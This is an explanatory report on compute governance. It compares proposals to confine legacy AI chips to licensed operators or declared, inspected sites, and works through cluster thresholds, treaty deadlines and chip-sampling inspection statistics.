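# Confining Legacy AI Accelerators to Licensed or Inspected Data Centers

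## What does it mean to confine AI chips to licensed or inspected sites?

Confining AI chips means allowing them to run only at sites that an authority has approved or can inspect, or allowing only companies it has vetted to hold them. Anyone else who wanted to use the chips would rent access over a network. Researchers discuss the idea mainly for chips already in circulation, because most of those chips lack a trustworthy built-in way for an outsider to check or limit what they do. Confinement is a form of compute governance, the attempt to regulate advanced AI through the hardware it needs, since hardware occupies physical space and draws power, while software and data are easy to copy and send abroad.

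### Chips, clusters and units

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Nvidia's H100 is a widely used accelerator, and others are usually compared with it. High-end data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

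Engineers measure the size of a training job by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Training the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One H100 at its full rated speed would need about 96 years to do that, and a thousand of them, sharing the work perfectly, would need five weeks.

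Chips that train a model together need a network to share their results. In a common arrangement, each chip works through its own portion of the training data, and the chips then pool the resulting corrections before taking the next step. They repeat this many thousands of times, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training the most advanced systems, and give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale. Most proposed rules therefore apply to sets of chips above a certain size rather than to single chips.

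Regulators need a common unit to compare sets of different chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Scher and colleagues also express the unit as "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100, this is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Their draft applies to any "covered cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more memory than 16 H100s carry (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if their servers are connected by links with a combined capacity above 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same job over a network. It therefore takes three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building to make a covered cluster.

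The figure of 16 is based on how long training takes. With 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which their draft would start to require official approval. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which the draft would ban training.

### What on-chip mechanisms would do

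An on-chip mechanism is a feature in a chip or its firmware (the low-level code that operates it) that reports or restricts the chip's location, workload or operation. If such mechanisms were reliable, an authority could oversee a chip without controlling the building it is in.

A chip would report its location by answering challenges from servers at known places, signing each answer with a secret key that its owner cannot read. The server would time the reply and convert the delay into a distance, and distances from several servers would narrow the chip's position to a region. An owner who slowed the replies would only make the location less certain, which a regulator could treat as grounds for suspicion. Faster replies are the greater worry, because a private line can make a chip look nearer to a server than it is. O'Gara and colleagues propose countering this with many measurements from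 many servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, rates this "ping-based" method, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most robust and feasible way to verify location. It also warns of significant shortcomings.

To attest to a workload, a chip would measure its own activity, for instance by counting clock cycles, and sign the reading so that any tampering could be detected. An authority could then compare the total with what the owner had declared. It is harder to tell from such readings whether the chip was training a model or running one, and harder still to prove what data a model was trained on.

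A renewable operating licence would go further by giving the authority continuing control over the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computing. Once the chip had used that amount, it would stop or slow down until its owner obtained another key. Each licence would carry one chip's identity number and a sequence number, so the owner could not copy it to another chip or use it twice. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likens these licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

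CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, but that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders. Under a governance scheme, the person with a motive to tamper may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as needed. The H100 can encrypt traffic between a single chip and its host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that protecting a job spread over many chips would also need encryption hardware on the direct links between them.

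Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is one example of current practice. When Nvidia described it in December 2025, it was optional software that customers installed themselves. Nvidia also stated that its GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100) have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service covers the H100's generation, but Nvidia offers its cryptographic check of a chip's authenticity and configuration only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

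*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use the service, which had been voluntary. The service then covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The two figures differ in date and scope, but the great majority of chips are still outside the service.

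### What can be done with chips already sold

An ungoverned chip is one without a trustworthy mechanism of this kind, and a legacy chip is an ungoverned chip already in circulation. Governments have several options for dealing with legacy chips.

Governments could leave existing chips alone and write rules only for new ones. The existing chips would then become less useful for frontier development as they age. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, draw on an Epoch AI analysis to estimate that an old generation of accelerators stops being useful for developing frontier models 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. The old chips would still work for everything else.

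Registration creates a record of the chips without moving them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require each government to list the location, type, number, serial numbers and interconnections of the chips in its covered clusters, and to update the list at least every 90 days. An authority with only a register can learn where chips are supposed to be, but not what they compute.

Owners could retire chips by switching them off and letting inspectors confirm that they stay off, or by destroying them under supervision. Scher and colleagues would treat even broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials had certified their destruction, so that an owner could not simply claim that a missing chip had failed.

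A retrofit adds a verification or control mechanism after sale. Petrie and Aarne rule out the most secure version for existing accelerators, since nobody can build new circuits into a finished chip. That leaves three substitutes:

- **Added hardware.** Technicians could plug a monitoring device into a spare slot in the server, or replace the network card with one that checks the traffic passing through it. An attacker can separate such a part from the accelerator more easily than a built-in circuit, so it may need a sealed enclosure that shows signs of tampering.
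- **New firmware.** The manufacturer could issue an update under which the chip needs periodic authorisation to continue working. This is quicker to deploy, but its strength depends on the limited security hardware already in the device.
- **New software.** This is also quick to deploy, and the owner can easily modify or replace it.

Confinement leaves the chip unmodified and restricts who may run it or where, relying on locks, inspectors, contracts and records to enforce limits that the circuitry cannot. In practice a government would probably combine confinement with other measures. It must register chips before it can confine them, and chips gathered in known places are easier to retrofit later. It might also exempt small holdings. Scher and colleagues would let sets of chips below the covered size stay outside declared facilities, provided that nobody links them into larger sets, rotates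 them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing capacity when an agreement begins, and leave the authorities to search for the rest.

### Licensing the operator and licensing the place

A confinement rule allows a covered chip to run only if its holder or its location is on an approved list. Approving holders and approving locations are two different systems.

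In the operator model, the authority approves companies. A vetted cloud provider may hold covered chips and rent out their use if it keeps track of its customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) supplies most of the reasoning behind this model. It proposes that compute providers secure the systems they host, record how much computing each customer uses, verify customers' identities and certain facts about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. It compares providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding on the state's behalf. The paper explicitly focuses on the legal entities that own and operate data centers, not the buildings. It includes firms that supply computing only to themselves, so that a developer could not escape these duties by calling its use internal. A confinement rule would go beyond the paper's proposal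 by banning anyone other than approved providers from holding covered chips.

In the place model, the authority approves or records buildings. A licensed site needs official permission before covered chips may run there. A declared site is one whose location and chip inventory the operator has reported to an authority that may inspect it. Scher and colleagues use declared sites, which they want to be open to physical inspection and few enough to monitor. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Which company uses the site matters much less than whether the chips are there and what they are used for.

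An authority could combine the models by requiring a vetted provider at a declared site. With only one in place, an approved company might keep its chips in buildings that no inspector has seen, or a declared building might house the chips of a firm that nobody has vetted.

### Ownership, custody and use

Possessing a chip can mean owning it, having custody of it, or being able to use it, and much of the confusion about confinement comes from treating these as one thing. Ownership is legal title, meaning the right to sell the chip and keep the proceeds. Custody is physical control, including control over who enters the room and the ability to cut the power. Use is the ability to run work on the chip, whether on site or remotely. Cloud customers already use chips they neither own nor have custody of, and a company that places its own servers in a rented data center keeps title but gives up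 some custody.

Consolidation means gathering scattered chips into fewer, monitored sites, and it need not change who owns or uses them. Scher and colleagues would leave large data centers in place, privately owned but monitored. They foresee that smaller sets of chips might have to move into larger facilities, with their owners continuing to use them remotely.

A hypothetical university laboratory keeps 64 H100s in eight servers in a basement machine room. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues quote, about $500,000 for 16, the chips cost roughly $2 million. The cluster is four times the covered size, and by the same arithmetic as before, it could perform 10²² FLOP in under two days and 10²⁴ in about six months.

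Under a place model built on the draft treaty, the university would report the room and every chip in it to its government. The government would have 120 days from the treaty's start to complete its register and bring all covered clusters into declared facilities. If the room became a declared site, inspectors would need access to it. The university might also have to move its mail and storage servers elsewhere, since the draft discourages housing AI chips with unrelated computers. If the country had too many small sites to monitor, the chips would move to a larger one, after at least 14 days' notice and with the approval of the treaty's technical body. The laboratory could not avoid these requirements by dividing its servers among four buildings, because the draft forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rule.

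Under an operator model, the university would instead have to become an approved holder of the machines or let one take them over. To qualify, it would have to secure the machines, record who used them and how much computing they used, check the identity of students, visitors and industrial partners, and shut out anyone who broke the rules. Otherwise it could sign the machines over to a vetted provider under a hosting contract, or sell them and rent computing time. Either way, it would become a customer and have to pass a know-your-customer check, in which the provider establishes who a client is and who owns or controls it. A hosted cluster could stay in the basement as long as the provider controlled the room.

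| Arrangement for the 64 chips | Ownership | Custody | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | University | University | Laboratory, on site |
| Place model: the room becomes a declared site | University | University, open to inspectors | Laboratory, for permitted work |
| Place model: the chips move to a larger declared site | University | Operator of that site | Laboratory, remotely, for permitted work |
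| Operator model: the university wins approval | University | University, as an approved holder | Laboratory, with identity checks and records |
| Operator model: hosting contract | University | Vetted provider | Laboratory, as a vetted customer |
| Operator model: sale | Vetted provider | Vetted provider | Any vetted customer, including the laboratory if it pays |

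## What has been proposed, and for which chips?

The rules applied to the university laboratory come from a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It is the most detailed plan for gathering existing AI chips into inspected sites. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until developers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. Other researchers have more modest aims, such as enforcing whatever limits governments agree on or keeping advanced chips out of certain countries. The aim determines how many chips a scheme can miss and still succeed, and therefore whether it needs to confine old chips at all.

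### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would enforce the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and the approval rule above 10²², and would also prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the treaty. A Coalition Technical Body would track the chips and check how owners use them.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips remain a danger even as factories turn out far more new ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A hidden cluster large enough to break the ban stays large enough, however many chips other people buy. They also don't think governments could rely on owners to volunteer their chips, because some would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

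Article V of the draft therefore sets up something like stock control in a warehouse. The opening count is the register of covered clusters, due within 120 days and renewed at least every 90. After that, the draft tries to close the ways in which a chip could drop out of the record:

- **Transfers.** On top of the 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, inspectors may watch each move. For a move between countries, both governments agree with the body on the route, the custody of the chips and their receipt. In an emergency the chips may move first, with notice as soon as practicable.
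- **Scrap.** Officials certify the destruction of broken and surplus chips, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission.

With these records, inspectors could take the last register, add the arrivals, subtract the departures and certified destructions, and compare the result with the number of chips present. A shortfall would suggest diversion. The method would not detect chips that nobody declared, so the opening count matters most.

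Gathering the chips would also help if a government later abandoned the treaty, because the others could watch its chips more easily and disable them if necessary. Scher and colleagues expect that prospect to discourage cheating.

The draft applies to combined computing capacity rather than to a list of chip models. Its definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and may extend to hardware that was designed for other work but that owners can effectively repurpose. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server, exceeds the threshold of 16 H100s, and a large enough collection of ordinary machines could in principle exceed it too. According to *Summary* (2026), a short account of the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so between about 50 and 160 such PCs in one building would match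 16 H100s. No household comes close to that number, but a large gaming café or an animation studio might reach it, unless negotiators wrote an exception into the annex that is supposed to define AI chips precisely.

Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembled a new cluster from loose chips below the threshold. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every such chip, partly because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters.

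### Where the figure of 16 comes from

The line follows from the training limits by division. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another, and Scher and colleagues assume that they achieve half their peak speed. The halving cancels the doubling, so each chip contributes about its 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations a second:

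- 16 chips × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer could not stay under the limit by using lower-precision numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would take twice as long to reach the limit.

Scher and colleagues accept that the owner of an unmonitored cluster could exceed the lower limit, because they think training on that scale probably poses minimal risk. The limit on further training of older models is less secure. At the same speed, 16 H100s reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone could download an openly released model and train it past the limit on chips that no inspector visits.

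The memory test in the definition caps the total memory of each set of chips. Scher and colleagues include it to make another workaround harder, in which developers spread a training run over many small sets, each below the limit on speed.

### Is the line too low?

Critics say a threshold of 16 H100s, which MIRI describes as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab, is too low. About 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, according to an estimate that MIRI cites, and GPT-4 was the first. Sixteen H100s would need 20 years to reach that level. The critics argue that if those models have not caused a catastrophe, governments could safely leave larger clusters alone. For example, raising the threshold to 64 H100s would spare many laboratories, and a cluster of that size would still need about five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

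The underlying dispute is about the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, since the chip line depends on it. With the same two-year margin, a ban at 10²⁵ would put the line at 160 H100s, and a ban at 10²⁷ would put it at 16,000. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the 10²⁴ threshold, mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence and that developers discover what a model can do only after training it. The paper compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

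They also expect a fixed amount of computing to produce better models over time, citing an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. They add that more recent data suggest a faster decline. At the slower rate, by the time a treaty took effect, which they assumed would be one or two years after they wrote, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of writing. Past experience with models of a given size is therefore a poor guide to what the same amount of computing will produce later, which weakens the critics' case.

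The same trend weakens the 16-chip line. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the line would have to drop to about five H100s after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, which is one reason they would also restrict research into better training methods. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Without the research restrictions, the chip line would delay the danger by only a few years.

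Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that setting the threshold too low would sacrifice a great deal of value and that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. They are not committed to the exact numbers. They chose 16 partly because still smaller clusters would be even harder to find, although they allow for a later reduction to eight. An earlier version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), already had the limit of 16 and the possible reduction to eight, and MIRI's summary of May 2026 kept the limit unchanged. The case for caution supports a low limit in general, but the exact figure of 16 is a compromise between what Scher and colleagues would like to control and what they think governments could find.

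### Which clusters stay and which move

Under an appendix to the draft, owners of existing clusters could keep using their chips for permitted work, such as running finished models, but only in facilities that meet security and monitoring rules. Governments might also buy chips outright, or offer incentives such as subsidised electricity in a monitored facility to owners who preferred to keep theirs. They could buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repaired them for use elsewhere.

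Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place if their operators installed tamper-evident equipment and adequate physical security. If that proved impossible, the chips would have to move. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into a manageable number of secured facilities. The appendix has no general rule for clusters between those sizes. Their treatment would presumably depend on how well a government could secure and monitor each site.

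Governments would deal with the largest clusters first, because those could break the training limits soonest and are the easiest to find. Most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so the authorities would be monitoring most of the chips early on, before they had reached most of the clusters. The timetable compares as follows with the time each size of cluster would need to reach the training limits, under the same assumptions as before.

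| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Clusters above this size registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

At the size thresholds of 10,000 H100-equivalents and below, each deadline falls close to the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of just over 100 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring shortly before it could finish an illegal run. The protection is weaker for clusters just below each threshold. One with 99 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 118 days, but the authorities might not register it until the second year, which would give its owner time for six illegal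 runs.

The timetable also conflicts with the treaty it is meant to implement. The appendix allows up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100, but Article V allows only 120 days, so a government that followed the appendix could be in breach of Article V for about 20 months.

One can partly reconcile the two. Under the appendix's schedule, owners should have reported all covered clusters by Day 100, leaving the remaining time to find those who had not. But Article V makes governments responsible for locating the clusters, whether or not the owners come forward. The draft therefore legally binds governments to a 120-day deadline that Scher and colleagues do not expect them to meet for the smallest clusters. In their notes on the article, they discuss a staged alternative, in which governments would have 10 days to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above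 10,000. They warn that stages would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Negotiators could resolve the conflict by setting one deadline for owners to declare their clusters and a later one for governments to complete their searches.

### A register without general confinement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, mainly want to equip new AI chips with a security processor, sealed in with the chip, that can prove what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. Governments could use these "guarantees" to enforce whatever norms they had agreed on, such as a requirement to run safety tests before releasing a model. Chips without the processor, including old ones, would remain a problem because someone could assemble a large number of them and ignore the norms.

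They would begin with a census, based on chipmakers' sales records and any registers that governments already hold. They expect high coverage to be fairly easy to achieve, since a few multinational companies own the vast majority of these chips, house them in a limited number of large data centers and already keep records for export control. Because a register is cheap to keep, they would also set a low threshold for registration. If old chips later turned out to be more dangerous than expected, governments would know where to find them.

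Inspectors would then visit registered chips at random to check that the registered owner still controlled each chip and that it had not become part of a powerful unregistered cluster. They would also visit data centers at random to look for clusters missing from the register. Such a system can deter cheating without inspecting everyone if owners cannot predict the visits and violations have consequences.

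An international body would set size limits for clusters of old chips, one above which a cluster would need extra oversight and another above which it would be banned. Aarne and Petrie give no figures because the limits would depend on the policy and technology of the time. The body could lower the limits if oversight worked badly or if models trained on such clusters proved more dangerous than expected, and raise them if things went well. Aarne and Petrie also hope that manufacturers could recall and retrofit some old chips.

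Their report mentions confinement only as one possible precaution. They note that restricting unequipped chips to well-regulated data centers would make it harder for malicious actors to obtain them. Without this restriction, a registered chip could stay in its owner's building as long as the cluster remained within the limits.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, even though the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-center chips. They doubt that enough of these cards exist to build a rival to the largest clusters, and anyone who tried would attract attention by taking a growing share of the market. Sellers might have to document a random sample of sales to show that the cards went to ordinary customers. Recalling the cards would also be impractical. Malicious users could still run or adapt models on them, a threat Aarne and Petrie would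 leave largely to police, intelligence agencies and developers who keep their most powerful models secure.

They also accept gaps elsewhere. Perfect coverage would be difficult, and nobody could prove conclusively that a government had no secret data center, especially if it had pressed companies to falsify their records. They aim to reduce the missing capacity until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

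This tolerance rests on a different view of progress in AI methods. Scher and colleagues worry that better methods will bring dangerous models within reach of ever smaller clusters. Aarne and Petrie argue that the same methods also improve the largest models, so those with the most computing stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences. They conclude that governing the frontier as it advances will likely be enough. That may hold for dangers that a stronger AI system can counter, but it is less reassuring about a single catastrophic model, which Scher and colleagues fear most, because there might be no second chance to respond.

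### Licences for operators, chips and computation

Several other plans would require some kind of permission for the hardware without gathering it into particular places. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), comes closest to the operator model. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, describes its licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need one licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another to build an application that made a licensed model significantly more capable. A third, the compute licence, would apply to cloud providers and data centers that exceed 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the speed of about 100 H100s. Holders would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. The rule applies equally to old and new chips, so a data center full of legacy chips would need a licence if it exceeded that speed,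 but its owner would not have to move the chips.

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes licensing computation itself. In an example in its appendixes, the United States would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require companies to register runs above 10²⁵. Manufacturers would have to ensure that chips in any tightly connected cluster faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, regularly requested permission to keep running from a remote "governor". The governor would receive data on the chips' activity. It could approve a fixed amount of training or use at a time, and turn a model off by withholding the next approval. Aguirre thinks that existing chips could be retrofitted through software and firmware updates to meet many of these requirements, but that robust, long-term solutions would need new generations of chips.

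*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", a system for halting training runs above a set size, with 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. The system would combine limits built into the hardware and licences that chips need to operate with a global register, checks on buyers, export controls and quotas on chip production. The paper acknowledges that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready. Until they are, control of old chips would depend mainly on the register and the checks on buyers.

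| Proposal | Training banned above | Clusters covered above | What needs permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | Larger training runs, movement of chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100 H100s | Large training runs, operators, some applications |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | Continued operation of the chips |
| *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10²⁵ FLOP | no fixed size | Operation of the chips, exports |

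The 16-chip threshold leaves the least room for error relative to the ban it protects, although it looks by far the strictest in the table. A cluster just small enough to escape Scher and colleagues' rules could reach their limit in two years. At the same speed per chip, a cluster just below Aguirre's threshold would need 32 years to reach his limit, and one just below the threshold in *A Narrow Path* would need more than 300. To get the same margins, Scher and colleagues would have to control single chips, which they do not think is practical.

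Koopmanschap and Barten compared these four plans with four others in July 2026. They chose proposals that described enforcement or verification in substantial detail, and recorded which measures each one included. Seven of the eight included on-site inspectors, and seven included a register of chip locations. Only Scher and colleagues' draft included consolidation into monitored facilities.

Consolidation is unusual among the eight proposals, but this does not show that seven groups of experts considered and rejected it. Four of the eight focus on verification methods and set no training limits, so they had less need to specify where chips should be. The eight are also not fully independent. Scher is the first author of two, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from one of his papers. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on consolidation. A plan with a register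 and inspections also includes much of a place model already, because inspectors need to know which buildings to visit, but it does not include the power to order an owner to move chips.

### How many chips a scheme can afford to miss

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique identity number and an entry in a register. Records of every change of custody and random audits would follow, and later on-chip mechanisms. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to require ever larger training runs, so regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies and raise their thresholds over time, and chips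 that had fallen behind the frontier would gradually cease to matter. He also suggests consolidating frontier training in secure facilities run by the United States and its allies, but this would leave most existing chips where they are.

The draft treaty leaves far less room for hidden chips. A hundred hidden H100s, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices and making up about 0.0005% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in the Epoch AI count, could break its ban in 117 days. Breaking a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 hidden H100s, or about 0.5% of the total. To prevent even one forbidden run at the lower limit, a government therefore has to find and control almost every cluster, including those in university basements. At the higher limit, it could ignore such small clusters and watch the large data centers. An export-control regime has to account for chips that might cross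 a border, and could let owners in approved countries keep their legacy chips.

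## How would inspectors check a site?

Inspectors would need to know whether the declared chips are still in the building and whether anyone is using them for forbidden work. Lists, seals, cameras and surprise visits can show where the chips are. Establishing what they are used for is much harder, because a rack used to train a banned model looks the same from the aisle as one used to answer customers' questions.

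A hypothetical commercial data center has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, which is about the size at which the draft treaty would start to let chips stay where they are.

### Declaration and first count

The operator would have to submit a list of its chips, with their serial numbers, before the inspectors arrived. Otherwise, it could wait to see which rooms they searched and declare only the chips they found. For a site this large, Scher and colleagues propose posting officials and using aerial surveillance on the treaty's first day to stop anyone from removing chips before the count.

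The inspectors would then compare the list with the racks. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it on the hardware or through software. Reading it through software is quicker, but the software runs on a computer that the operator controls. Inspectors could sensibly start by reading all 10,000 numbers through software, then open randomly chosen servers and compare the markings on the chips. Shavit expects one inspector to examine at least 1,000 chips a year, including a check for tampering. At 1,000 chips each, ten inspectors would need a year to examine every chip in the building.

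### Keeping the count accurate

Before leaving, the inspectors would put numbered seals on the server cases and cage doors, so that nobody could remove a chip without breaking a seal. They would also install tamper-evident cameras over the aisles and the loading bay. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could introduce this low-tech combination of counting and cameras immediately if they had physical access, whereas most of the methods they review need years of development.

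Technicians at a site this size regularly replace failed parts, so a broken seal would not prove cheating. Inspectors would recount the servers with broken seals and use the recordings to see who had opened them.

Someone must also control what leaves the building. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories. The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile and X-ray some, but could not enter the factories. Chips are harder to control because an accelerator fits in a backpack, so guards at a data center would have to check people and parcels as well as trucks.

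Legitimate movements change the expected total. If the university's 64 chips moved in and 30 chips then failed, the operator would have to produce 10,064 chips at every count, including the 30 failed ones, until officials certified that those had been destroyed.

### How many chips to check

After the first count, inspectors could visit at random and check a sample. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing or swapped, each random pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is where it should be. The chance that n picks all do so is about (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one problem is about:

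1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the chips are missing and inspectors sample 150, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%. When a small fraction f is missing, a 95% chance of detection takes a sample of roughly 3 ÷ f, so halving that fraction doubles the sample. The figures below also account for inspectors not checking the same chip twice.

| Chips missing from 10,000 | Share missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of detection |
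|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | about 150 |
| 100 | 1% | about 290 |
| 17 | 0.17% | about 1,600 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

Under the draft treaty, a covered cluster would need at least 17 H100s. To detect in one visit that 17 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 16% of the chips at a site of almost any size, or about 16,000 at a site with 100,000.

Inspectors can spread their checks over several visits, because seventeen missing H100s would need nearly two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight quarterly visits with 220 checks each would give a 95% chance of discovering the loss. A hundred missing chips could reach the limit in 117 days, so inspectors could count on only one quarterly visit in that time and would need about 290 checks at each visit. That is around 1,160 checks a year, or roughly one inspector's work at Shavit's rate. If a thousand chips went missing, inspectors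 would discover the loss with almost any sample, but the chips could finish a banned run in 12 days, long before the next quarterly visit. Preventing a theft on that scale depends on the seals, cameras and guards.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- **The register is complete.** A sample drawn from a list cannot reveal chips that were never on it.
- **The operator cannot prepare.** Inspectors should stop all movement of hardware before they announce which chips they want to see. Otherwise the operator could borrow chips from another site or move them from room to room ahead of the count.
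- **Inspectors recognise a swapped chip when they see one.** If forged markings fool them half the time, a 2% loss behaves like a 1% loss, and 150 checks give a 78% chance of detection.
- **Inspectors pick individual chips.** It is tempting to open 19 servers and check all eight chips in each. But if the thief also took whole servers, that amounts to only 19 independent picks, and the chance of detection drops to 32%.

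The sampling approach comes from Shavit's paper, which uses samples to detect forbidden training as well as missing chips. In that design, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors examine randomly chosen chips and ask the owner to explain each fingerprint with records of the training run that produced it. The equation has the same form as the one above, but f becomes the share of chips that took part in the run multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved a fingerprint.

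Shavit calculates that 771 checks a year on an owner of 100,000 H100s would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would take 24,300 checks. By the same equation, a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 7,600. But the method needs security features that legacy chips lack, so inspectors who sample those chips can confirm only that the hardware is present and intact.

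### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover the space that the operator has declared. If another government suspected that the building had a second machine room, it could request a challenge inspection under Article X of the draft. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, officials could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

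A challenge inspection requires a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, although a refusal would raise suspicion. The 24-hour delay also makes these inspections less suited to discovering what chips have computed than to finding the chips. An operator would have ample time to stop a training run and delete the files, but could not easily empty a large machine room with officials at the gate.

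### Why occasional visits are not enough

An operator could pass every chip count and still break the rules, because all 10,000 chips might be in their racks but training a banned model. Inspectors would have only 28 hours before the training run reached the draft treaty's limit.

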